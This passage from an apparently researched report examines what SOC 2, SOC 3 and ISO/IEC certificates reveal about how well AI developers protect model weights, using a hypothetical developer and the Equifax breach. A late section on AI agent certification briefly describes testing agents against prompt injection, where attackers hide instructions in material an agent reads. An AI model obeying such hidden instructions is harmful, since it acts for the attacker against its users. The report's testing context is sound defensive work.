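The campaign widened after *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited suggestions for cutting immaterial disclosures to the SEC. On 10 April 2026, the same five associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 106 as well, or at least to narrow both items and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. According to freewritings.law (2026), they objected that Item 106 gives cybersecurity more prominence than any other risk. This objection is about what annual reports emphasize and doesn't depend on whether attackers read them.

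JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists another idea in the review, which is to simplify Item 106 so that it does not risk "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". In 2023, the SEC insisted that it wanted only to inform investors, not to influence how companies manage their security. Customers who worry about stolen model weights might welcome that influence.

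Both items still applied in early December 2026. The SEC had planned to propose changes in October to "rationalize disclosure practices", according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend other parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106. To repeal either item, the SEC would ordinarily have to publish a proposal, take comments and vote again.

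## How a SOC 2 examination works and what a SOC 3 report makes public

The SEC makes listed companies disclose whether they use outside security assessors, but not what the assessors examined. For a company that sells online services, the assessor is often an accounting firm carrying out a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination under rules written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The firm writes a long report for customers and a few other informed readers. The company can also order a SOC 3 report, which is shorter and meant for the public. The SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports resemble the full report and public letter of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, except that a company's customers can usually read the SOC 2 report.

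### The rules and a published example

The auditor works from three AICPA texts:

- the attestation standards, chiefly sections AT-C 105 and 205, which govern how the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports;
- the 2018 description criteria (DC section 200), which set out what a company must include when it describes its system;
- the 2017 trust services criteria (TSP section 100), against which the auditor judges the company's controls.

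The AICPA updated the guidance for the trust services criteria and the description criteria in 2022, and is now revising both sets of criteria and the attestation standards. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) describes drafts that would strengthen the attestation standards on evidence and risk assessment, none of which were final by 22 August. A draft of new trust services criteria followed in October, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a November proposal to update the description criteria.

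Few outsiders see SOC 2 reports, but METR, the evaluation group that checked the redactions in Anthropic's pilot risk report, has published its own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR tests AI models. METR holds confidential information because developers tell it about unreleased models.

### The company's description and assertion

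Management begins by describing the system's equipment, software, staff, data and procedures, and decides what to include in it. METR included the tools that deploy its code and store its passwords, but left out its developers' test environments. Larkfield could likewise describe the service its customers use and leave out the computers on which it trains its next model.

The description also contains the company's service commitments, which are its promises to users. METR promises, for example, to limit people's access to what their jobs require, encrypt customer data and scan regularly for weaknesses. Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable for keeping these promises. The auditor's opinion covers only the system and promises management has described.

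### Matching controls to criteria

The trust services criteria fall into five categories, and the company chooses which of them the examination will cover:

| Category | Subject |
|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and damage |
| Availability | Whether the system is running when customers need it |
| Processing integrity | Whether the system processes data completely and correctly |
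| Confidentiality | Protection of information that the company has designated as confidential |
| Privacy | Handling of personal information |

METR chose only the security category, which has 33 criteria under nine headings. The criteria range from the board's oversight of management to the approval of software changes. For each criterion, the company lists the controls that it thinks satisfy it.

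Criterion CC6.2, for example, requires a company to remove a user's credentials once that person is no longer authorised. METR meets it partly with a checklist for departing staff and a quarterly review of everyone's access. The criterion doesn't set a deadline, so an auditor could accept either METR's limit of three days for closing a leaver's accounts or Larkfield's limit of one day.

A single control can appear under several criteria. METR, for example, lists its checklist for departing staff under three. Counting the entries in a SOC 2 report therefore overstates the number of separate safeguards, and one neglected checklist could affect the auditor's conclusions on several criteria.

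### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

METR's report is a Type 1, which covers the design of the controls on a single date, in this case 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it four and a half months later. Insight Assurance concluded that the controls were suitably designed for METR to keep its promises, provided that they operated effectively and that Amazon, which hosts the platform, carried out the controls expected of it. It gave no opinion on whether METR's controls operated effectively.

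A Type 2 report answers that question for a stated period. The auditor tests the controls and lists each test with its result. The *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) for Iterative, a software company, covers only three months, while OpenAI's latest covers a year. A notice in Iterative's report lets the company display the AICPA's SOC logo for twelve months after the report's date. A customer who sees the logo may therefore be relying on year-old evidence from a three-month period.

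### How much a sample can miss

An auditor can rarely check every case in which a control should have worked, so the auditor usually tests a sample. Suppose the control fails in a share p of cases and the auditor picks n cases at random from a long list. Each case is sound with probability 1 − p, so the probability that the auditor finds no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a control fails 5% of the time, an auditor who tests 25 cases has about a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 60 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Auditors commonly use samples of roughly this size for controls that people carry out every day.

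| True failure rate | No failure found in 25 cases | In 40 cases | In 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

With samples like these, an auditor is likely to catch a control that staff routinely ignore but can easily miss one they occasionally skip. If a control fails 1% of the time, the auditor would need to test 299 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

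Whether a 1% failure rate matters depends on the control. If Larkfield reviews 1% of its staff's access rights a few days late, probably no harm will result. But suppose it exports weights 2,000 times in six months, and 20 of those exports lack the required second approval. A thief may need only one of those 20 to steal the weights, and an auditor who samples 25 exports has a 78% chance of missing them all.

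Even a sample that finds failures leaves the true failure rate very uncertain. Larkfield's assessor found two late account closures among 40 leavers, or 5%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor picks at random from a complete list. If every case comes from March, the sample can't reveal that the approval system broke down in May. And if an engineer copied weights without leaving an entry in the export log, no sample from that log, however large, could include the copy. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, addresses a similar problem by telling auditors to check a developer's inventory of models against its training logs. Larkfield's assessor could similarly compare the export log with records of network traffic.

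Sampling matters less for rules that software enforces. If Larkfield's system blocks every export that lacks two approvals, the auditor can attempt an export without them, confirm that it fails, and check that nobody changed the settings during the period. The auditor still has to find out who could have switched the rule off.

### Exceptions and the opinion

An auditor can find exceptions, such as the two accounts that Larkfield forgot to close, and still give a clean opinion. But a Type 2 report lists the exceptions with the test results, so customers can judge them for themselves.

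Forgotten accounts are a typical finding. The accounting firm EY surveyed more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported audits of customers' 2024 and 2025 financial statements, and found that logical access, meaning who can log in to what, accounted for 40% of the exceptions in SOC 2 reports. This is a share of exceptions, so it doesn't measure how often access controls fail. But it is a reason for customers to read the test results on access with some care, especially if they are worried about stolen weights.

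SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports are reliable only if the auditor did the work properly. Other accountants check auditors' work through peer review, but allegations of fabricated SOC 2 evidence have raised doubts about whether that work is done properly.

### Suppliers left out and duties left to customers

Most online services run partly on a supplier's computers. The company being examined can include the supplier's controls in the examination, or leave them out and state what it assumes the supplier does. METR left out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which its report calls a "subservice organization". It assumes that AWS guards the data centres and destroys old equipment safely. Insight Assurance did not examine whether AWS does either, and METR's report does not describe AWS's actual controls.

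This division of labour is reasonable because thousands of AWS customers could not each send an auditor into its buildings. METR instead reads AWS's SOC 2 report once a year. But a customer who wants to know whether METR's whole system is secure needs both reports, and has to check that the controls METR assumes AWS has match the ones AWS's auditor tested. AWS's report may also leave out some of AWS's own suppliers.

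For Larkfield, the missing supplier could be the cloud provider that keeps a copy of its weights. In a SOC 2 report, Larkfield would at least have to disclose that it relied on this provider to keep its promises to customers. But if the copy was only a backup for researchers, Larkfield might decide that the copy was outside the system.

The company may also assume that customers will take certain precautions. A provider of AI models might expect its customers to keep their access keys secret and to report when an employee who manages the account leaves. If a customer neglects these precautions, an intruder can misuse the account even though every control the auditor tested worked. METR states that its promises do not depend on such precautions.

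### Who may read a SOC 2 report

Insight Assurance addressed its opinion to METR and limited its use to METR's management, current and prospective users, business partners, the accountants who serve them, and regulators. These readers should understand the service, the criteria, the limits of internal controls and the parts of the system that suppliers handle. Use is restricted because an uninformed reader could misunderstand the report. For example, somebody who doesn't know that the examination left out AWS might think the auditor had inspected the data centres.

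Under the restriction, other people aren't meant to rely on the report, but it isn't secret, and METR was able to put it online. Anyone can now read which companies supply METR's password manager, monitoring software and staff login service. METR also discloses that it installs critical security patches within three days and other patches within seven. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, so they now know roughly how long they have to exploit it. METR may still have judged that openness was worth the risk, particularly as it asks developers to trust it with their secrets.

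Most companies impose secrecy separately, by contract. For example, Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page offers OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 to readers who accept its terms. Readers may use the report only to decide whether their own company should use OpenAI's services. They may show it only to colleagues who need it for that purpose, and they need OpenAI's written consent to pass it to anyone outside their corporate group. If a court orders a reader to disclose the report, the reader must warn OpenAI first, where the law permits.

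A bank considering buying ChatGPT can therefore read the auditor's test results. A journalist or academic who wants to know whether a foreign government could steal OpenAI's weights cannot get the results this way, because that isn't a permitted purpose. A bank that found something alarming in them would have to keep it confidential.

### What a SOC 3 report contains

A SOC 3 report uses the same trust services criteria as a SOC 2 report and gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective over a period, but anyone may read it. An auditor can often produce it from the work done for a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

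AWS publishes a SOC 3 report about its cloud, on which many AI developers run their models. The report names the auditor and gives the period covered, the auditor's opinion and management's assertion. It also lists the cloud services and regions that the examination covered, summarises how AWS runs the services, and states AWS's main promises to customers. It leaves out the auditor's individual tests and their results. The table compares this report with METR's SOC 2 report.

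| | METR's SOC 2 report | AWS's SOC 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Informed users, partners and regulators | Anyone |
| Opinion and assertion | Both, on design only | Both, on whether controls were effective |
| System | Detailed description, with suppliers' names | Shorter description, with services and regions |
| Controls matched to criteria | Full list | None |
| Tests and exceptions | None, because it is a Type 1 | None |

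A developer's customer can use AWS's report to check whether the examination covered a particular storage service in a particular region. Larkfield's customers would learn less from a letter about "Larkfield's systems". But AWS leaves its customers to set their own access permissions, so the report can't show whether a developer that stores its weights with AWS has set those permissions sensibly.

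A SOC 3 report protects a company's secrets well, but readers also can't tell from it whether the company passed easily or barely. If an auditor found a dozen exceptions and judged them all immaterial, the report would look the same as if there had been none. Customers with access to the SOC 2 report could tell the difference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic make public

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The previous report ended on 30 June 2025, so there is no gap. Only people with a portal account can open the new report. The portal's public text gives the dates and categories but does not mention any exceptions. StackPosture, an outside site that tracks companies' certifications, also lists on its *OpenAI* page a SOC 3 report that anyone could download in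 June 2026.

The scope is easier to check, because OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists the products that its auditors cover. These include ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming assistant Codex and the platform through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The list does not name the computer clusters on which OpenAI trains its models or the places where it stores their weights.

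The examination may still have covered weights. OpenAI has to load a model's weights onto its servers before the model can answer a customer, so some copies are probably on equipment that the auditor examined. The confidentiality category could cover weights too, if OpenAI designated them as confidential information within the system. But copies of unreleased models, backups and researchers' working files could all be somewhere else, and a list of products doesn't show whether the examination covered them.

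Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security, availability and confidentiality. Its help centre lists both Type 1 and Type 2 reports for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and directs readers to its trust portal to request copies. According to a document accompanying TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a Texas state approval for cloud services, Claude for Enterprise is in a production environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 auditor assessed. "Production" normally means the systems that serve customers. These descriptions do not mention training clusters or weight storage either.

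Google publishes SOC 3 reports on its cloud business, through which it sells access to its Gemini models. Like a report on OpenAI's products, a report on Google's cloud services does not have to cover the computers on which the company trains its models.

The developers may have an innocent reason for describing their scope in this way. Business customers mostly want to know whether their own data is safe, and SOC 2 is meant for companies that handle other people's data. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for more from companies that train models. It tells auditors to confirm that independent audits cover training environments, and to verify that developers sign weights and track their versions. Signing lets a developer detect that someone has altered the weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying them.

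### Why a clean opinion says little about state attackers

The trust services criteria do not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. The test they repeatedly use is whether a control is good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", which the company sets itself. Larkfield could promise to protect customers' conversations, choose controls that stop ordinary criminals, and receive a clean opinion. A competitor with defences against foreign intelligence services might spend fifty times as much and receive an opinion in nearly the same words. RAND's five security levels would distinguish the two companies, but a SOC 2 opinion does not include a security level.

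Criterion CC6.7 shows how much a SOC 2 examination depends on the controls a company chooses. It requires a company to restrict the movement and removal of information to authorised people and processes, which is close to what a customer would want to know about model weights. To meet it, METR encrypts portable devices, manages mobile devices centrally and encrypts sensitive data sent over public networks. None of these controls limits how much data an authorised employee can copy, although METR has firewalls and intrusion detection under a different criterion.

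These controls may be adequate for a small non-profit that doesn't train frontier models. If a frontier developer listed the same three, its auditor could object that they did not address the obvious risk to its model weights. But that objection would be harder to make if the developer had promised only to protect customers' data, because the weights belong to the developer. A stricter list of controls would help only if the developer chose to include it or the criteria required it.

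OpenAI and Anthropic both had SOC 2 reports in December 2026, when news came out of RAND's disputed ratings at or just below level 3. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, a company can pass a SOC 2 examination and still be unable to keep out skilled government hackers.

A SOC 2 examination can help even against well-funded attackers. Spies, like other attackers, use forgotten accounts and unpatched servers when they can, since it would be wasteful to use a valuable secret exploit on a company with easier ways in. An auditor who makes a company fix these problems forces attackers to use more expensive methods. But a reader can't tell from the auditor's opinion whether the company could withstand those methods.

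The AICPA's draft criteria would do little to change this. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus, which are considerations that help companies and auditors apply each criterion. They cover AI governance, monitoring of models, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data, disclosure of AI-generated output, management of training data and automated decisions. The list does not include theft of model weights, though the general criteria on access would still apply to the weights. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed.

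### The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA also announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The resulting review combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

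The SOC 2 and AIUC-1 parts produce different kinds of evidence. In the SOC 2 part, an accountant examines whether the company's staff and systems followed its controls. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the service, an AIUC-1 auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and then the agent itself is tested. KPMG, which had one of its own AI tools certified in August 2026, lists tests for invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

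AIUC-1 also requires retesting. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI software to auditors, announced in May that its agents had passed. It said the testing involved thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests at least every quarter. Frequent retesting suits AI products because a developer can replace the underlying model at any time, and earlier results may not apply to the new one. Such a change can leave a yearly SOC 2 report badly out of date.

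The tests cover how an agent behaves when someone uses or attacks it. An agent could pass all of them even as someone stole the weights of its underlying model. Customers would therefore still have to rely on the SOC 2 part for evidence about theft, and that part would have the same limits on its scope and controls. Quarterly retesting would be just as useful for the defences around weights, which can change whenever a developer opens a new data centre or gives another team access.

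## What ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates show

OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a newer one for AI. Each standard sets requirements for a management system, which is a company's routine for finding risks, deciding what to do about them and checking that staff follow through. A certificate for Larkfield would mean that an outside auditor had found such a routine at work, not that the auditor thought the weights were hard to steal.

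### Scope, risks and controls

Larkfield first chooses a scope, which can be anything from one office to a whole corporation (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, 2026). Within that scope, it lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each event would be, and chooses a response. It can add controls, stop the risky activity, pass some of the cost to an insurer or supplier, or accept the risk.

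The company sets its own threshold for accepting a risk. Suppose Larkfield scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and acts on any result of 10 or more. It gives a harm score of 5 to the risk that a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to copy the weights. If it rates the likelihood at 2, the result is 10 and it has to act, but if it rates the likelihood at 1, the result is 5 and the manager responsible can accept the risk. Hardly anyone has good data on how often spies bribe engineers, so either rating would be hard to prove wrong.

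Larkfield then compares its controls with Annex A of the standard, a list of 93 reference controls. APNIC's *A comprehensive guide to achieving ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification* (2024) divides them into organisational, people, physical and technological controls. ISMS.online's *What is Annex A, and what has changed?* lists 11 that were new in the 2022 edition, including one on preventing data leaks. Companies use Annex A, which isn't a set of minimum requirements, to check that they haven't accidentally neglected a control they need, as the SecAware blog (2022) said of the previous edition.

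The comparison produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary, with its reasons, and says whether each is in place. It also has to justify leaving out any of the 93. Three lines from Larkfield's statement might read:

| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Yes, in place | Former employees could copy weights |
| Outsourced development | No | Larkfield's own staff write all its software |
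| Data leakage prevention | No | Larkfield rates theft by staff as very unlikely |

Leaving out the control on outsourced development is harmless if the reason is true. Leaving out data leakage prevention could let an attacker steal Larkfield's weights, but it is consistent with the low score in the risk assessment. An auditor could challenge that score if Larkfield had ignored obvious evidence, such as earlier attempts to recruit its engineers. But the standard, like the SOC 2 criteria, doesn't require a company to be able to stop any particular attackers, so the auditor can't refuse a certificate merely because Larkfield accepted a risk that would alarm its customers.

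### The audits

The certification audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents, then checks whether its staff do what the documents describe. The company must fix any serious failure before the certifier issues the certificate, but for a minor one it usually needs only a plan for correcting it. The certificate typically lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between and a fuller audit before renewal. According to research cited by Özmen and colleagues, certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000.

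Companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. A customer who receives a certificate for the 2013 edition should ask for a newer one.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 follows the same pattern of scope, risk assessment, statement of applicability and repeated audits, but has its own list of 38 reference controls. These cover topics such as the quality of training data, what a developer tells users about a system, and human oversight. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

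The social assessment is probably the most useful addition for protecting against weight theft. Under ISO/IEC 27001, Larkfield might consider only how a theft would harm Larkfield itself. When it assesses effects on society, it could consider what a thief might do with a model that no longer had safeguards, and then decide that the weights need better protection. But a developer could ignore theft in this assessment and concentrate on biased or false answers from the systems it runs itself.

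ISO/IEC 42001 adds little on preventing theft. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* assigns access control, encryption and network security to ISO/IEC 27001. The Cloud Security Alliance also notes that organisations can set the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certification as they see fit. A certificate for a chatbot therefore needn't cover the cluster the developer used to train its model.

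### Reading a certificate

One example is Microsoft's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a copy of which the Thai drinks company Osotspa posted on its sustainability website. In the *Certificate of Registration* (2024), the American audit firm Schellman certifies that Microsoft operates an information security management system that conforms to the standard.

| On the certificate | What a reader learns | What remains unknown about weights |
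|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation | The legal entity that holds the certificate | Whether the teams that train models follow the certified routine |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | The current edition of the standard | Which controls Microsoft left out, and which risks it accepted |
| Schellman Compliance, LLC | Whom to ask whether the copy is genuine | What the auditors tested, and what they found |
| First registered 29 November 2011 | Microsoft has years of experience with such audits | Whether the early audits covered any AI systems |
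| Issued 15 May 2024, expires 17 June 2026 | This copy is out of date by December 2026 | Whether the defences changed between audits |
| Version 14A, derived from another certificate | There is a parent certificate to ask for | Whether the parent has a wider scope |

The dates are just over two years apart, so Schellman probably reissued the certificate partway through a three-year cycle. The expiry date doesn't mean that Microsoft lost its certification. A customer can look up the current status in Schellman's public directory, which also shows suspensions. Under Schellman's *ISO business policy*, a certificate is invalid while it is suspended, even if its printed expiry date hasn't passed.

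The scope statement is the part to read most carefully. It describes the activities that the management system supports. The rules for certifiers also require the certificate to identify the sites it covers. Even if Larkfield's certificate listed a data centre that holds weights, a customer wouldn't know whether the auditor had checked the servers storing them or only the locks on the building.

An accreditation mark means that an outside body has checked the certifier's competence, not Larkfield's defences. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certifier accredited by the US body ANAB, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) now sets additional requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

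A reader could fill some of these gaps with the statement of applicability, which would show that Larkfield had left out data leakage prevention. Companies tend to guard this document more closely than the certificate. IBM, according to its *ISO 27001* page, publishes its certificates but treats its statements of applicability as confidential and supplies them on request. The statement also wouldn't show how Larkfield scored the danger from foreign spies, because those scores are in the risk assessment.

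### Which developers hold certificates

OpenAI describes the scope of both its certificates in *Security & privacy*. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management systems that support its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's July 2026 product list also includes Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for teachers and healthcare. OpenAI publishes the certificate and lists a statement of applicability on its trust portal.

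OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 management system has a wider scope, covering its consumer and business products "and models" in its role as both producer and provider of AI. But that standard offers little protection against theft, and OpenAI describes the scope of the security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in terms of products. As with its SOC 2 report, these descriptions don't make clear which copies of the weights the security audit covered.

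Anthropic lists both certificates for its commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an outside register, adds very little. It gives the company's name, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope, so a reader can't tell from it which of Anthropic's systems an auditor examined.

Microsoft and Google Cloud also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to the think tank CEPA, which calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. AWS obtained one in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, through which it sells access to AI models. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. The French developer Mistral answers yes in *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?*, but then writes that it "complies with" ISO 27001. A company can comply with a standard without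 being certified, so a customer should ask Mistral for the certificate itself.

### Do certified companies do better?

Few companies calculate what they gain from their security spending, as *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) points out. Researchers have therefore often looked at share prices instead. In a typical event study, they estimate how a company's shares would have moved on an ordinary day, given the movement of the whole market, and subtract this from what actually happened:

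abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily gain when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. If a share rises 1.5% on the day its company announces a certificate, and the formula predicts 1%, the abnormal return is 0.5%. The researchers then average the abnormal returns over many companies.

Özmen and colleagues summarise four studies of certification and company performance:

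| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka (2011) | 32 US companies | No significant effect on share prices |
| Hsu and colleagues (2016) | 25 companies in Europe and the US | No evidence of a positive effect on share prices |
| Deane and colleagues (2019) | 111 announcements | Positive effect on share prices |
| Podrecca and colleagues (2022) | 143 US-listed companies | Higher profitability and labour productivity |

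The first three results may conflict less than they appear to, because the two smaller studies could easily have missed an effect that the larger one detected. If abnormal returns typically vary by about 2 percentage points between companies, the average abnormal return in a sample of 25 companies would have to reach about 0.8% before researchers could confidently distinguish it from chance. With 111 announcements, about 0.4% would be enough.

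Even a real rise in share prices wouldn't show that certified companies are harder to hack. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so investors may expect more sales. A fifth study, by Garg and colleagues (2025), is more relevant to security because it examined share price crashes among companies that had suffered breaches. It found that certification didn't fully prevent crashes, though it might soften investors' reactions. This finding doesn't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches.

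*No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*, by the training and certification company PECB, makes a more direct argument. PECB has an interest in the answer, but the larger problem is that few companies are certified. PECB counts 22,349 in 2013, a tiny share of the world's businesses. If certified companies made up 2% of those large enough to suffer a huge breach, and certification did nothing to protect them, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still have a 67% chance of containing none of them.

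A proper comparison of breach rates would also have to account for selection, because better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, half are well run and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and half are badly run and have a 6% chance. Certification doesn't change these chances, but 60% of the well-run companies get certified and only 20% of the badly run ones do. The certified group then has a breach rate of 3% and the uncertified group 4.7%. Someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that certification prevents more than a third of breaches.

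Selection could also make certified companies look worse than they should, because a company may seek certification when it has just suffered a breach or because it holds data that attackers want. Researchers could avoid both problems by studying companies that became certified for reasons unrelated to their security, such as a large customer suddenly demanding it of all its suppliers. It's reasonable to think that certification helps companies that add missing controls in order to pass, but without studies of that kind, nobody can say by how much.

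### Equifax before its 2017 breach

When hackers stole the personal data of more than 143 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company, the company had been certified under ISO/IEC 27001 since at least 2011. EY CertifyPoint, part of the accounting firm EY, was the certifier and carried out audits every year. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.'s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019) gives the best account of what the certificate covered.

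The hackers got in through a known flaw in the software behind a website where customers could dispute their credit records. Equifax learned of the flaw and its patch on 8 March 2017 and sent an internal alert, but employees didn't install the patch on that site. A scanning tool then missed the flaw because it checked the wrong directory. The hackers entered on 13 May and went unnoticed for about 77 days, partly because Equifax had let a digital certificate on its network expire. Its firewalls also let them query hundreds of database tables that had nothing to do with the website.

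The hacked systems were within the certificate's scope, which covered all of Equifax's sites, in more than 13 countries. The certifier audited only a sample of those sites. Since at least 2014, it had not audited the Toronto headquarters of Equifax Canada, where most of that company's security staff worked. If a certificate covers 16 sites and the certifier visits 4 of them each year, chosen at random, any one site has a 42% chance of going three years without a visit.

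The hackers broke into the American parent company's systems, so a visit to Toronto might not have prevented the theft. The Commissioner's report doesn't establish whether the auditors had examined the website that the hackers used, but it does show that a certificate with a worldwide scope can mislead readers about how much an auditor has inspected.

Companies that handle payment cards have to meet a separate industry standard, PCI-DSS, and the scope of the audit should include every system that holds card data. Equifax had left out a database containing the card details of Canadians who had paid by phone, and the hackers got into it.

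Other tests had given clearer warnings. In December 2015 a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, found that Equifax's external network did not meet its security objectives, and a test a year later found that the situation was still inadequate. Equifax Canada had access to these reports but relied on the certificate anyway. The Commissioner considered ISO/IEC 27001 a suitable standard and the certifier a suitable firm, and accepted that a company can generally rely on such a certificate if nothing contradicts it, but Equifax Canada had evidence that contradicted it. An ordinary customer would have had only the certificate and could not have known about the failed tests.

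After the breach, Equifax told investors that some of its ISO certifications had been suspended and that some customers' contracts required them. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended* relays a MarketWatch story that also raised a possible conflict of interest, because EY audited Equifax's accounts as well.

The Commissioner recommended that Equifax Canada submit an external audit report and certification every two years for six years, covering all the Canadian personal data that its parent company processed. Because this scope is defined by the data that needs protection, it includes even a forgotten database that holds such data. An AI developer could similarly ask its certifier to cover every copy of its weights, wherever it is stored.

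## How much a short audit opinion tells its reader

Equifax Canada had test reports that contradicted its certificate, but a customer who reads a public letter usually has nothing to compare it with. How much one favourable opinion should change the customer's mind depends mostly on how often careless companies get the same opinion.

### Bayes' rule for a clean letter

Call a company sound if it really meets the criteria. A reader starts with some belief that the company is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the belief after a clean letter:

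P(sound | clean) = P(sound) × P(clean | sound) / [P(sound) × P(clean | sound) + P(unsound) × P(clean | unsound)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(clean | unsound) is the chance that an unsound company gets a clean opinion.

Suppose a customer thinks it 70% likely that Larkfield is sound, and sound companies get clean opinions 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 companies like Larkfield, 700 are sound, and 686 of those get a clean opinion. If lax assessors pass 60% of the 300 unsound companies, another 180 get one, so 686 of the 866 companies with clean opinions are sound, or about 79%. If strict assessors pass only 10% of the unsound companies, another 30 get one, and the share that are sound rises to 686 of 716, or about 96%.

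| Unsound companies that get a clean opinion | Belief after a clean letter | Belief after a modified letter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 5% |
| 60% | 79% | 10% |
| 90% | 72% | 32% |
| 98% | 70% | 70% |

A customer can't tell from the letter which row applies. The assessor's reputation, the size of its samples and the later record of companies it passed give some idea. If companies can try several assessors and publish only the best result, the row that applies is further down than any one assessor's strictness suggests.

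By the same arithmetic, readers learn little from an opinion that nearly every company receives. If 99% of all companies get clean letters, a clean letter can raise a reader's confidence from 70% to at most 71% (0.70 divided by 0.99), however skilled the assessors are. Readers would learn much more from a modified letter, but few would ever see one.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that the audits are useless, because companies may fix their defences before the assessor signs, so that most of them deserve to pass. If so, customers should already have more confidence in any company that has to undergo an audit, and the letter adds little to that confidence.

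Readers also have to work out what "meets the criteria" implies about the risks they care about. Suppose 40% of sound companies could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and 5% of unsound ones could. Before reading the letter, the customer should think it about 30% likely that Larkfield could. A clean letter from a strict assessor raises this only to 39%. Even an infallible assessor couldn't raise it above 40%, so more demanding criteria would help this customer more than a better audit.

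### Why a certifier might choose to reveal little

An assessor that knows a lot about a company may still prefer to publish only a pass or a fail. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that examines sellers and decides what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

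Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to buyers, and only its seller knows the amount. The certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers can't tell certified products apart, so they pay the average, $50. They assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, so they offer that seller nothing. Every seller would therefore pay almost $50 for a certificate that contains no information.

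If the certifier published exact values instead, its most profitable fee would be $25. Only the half of sellers with the better products would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per seller. It would need a real pass mark only if some products had negative value and it had to keep them out.

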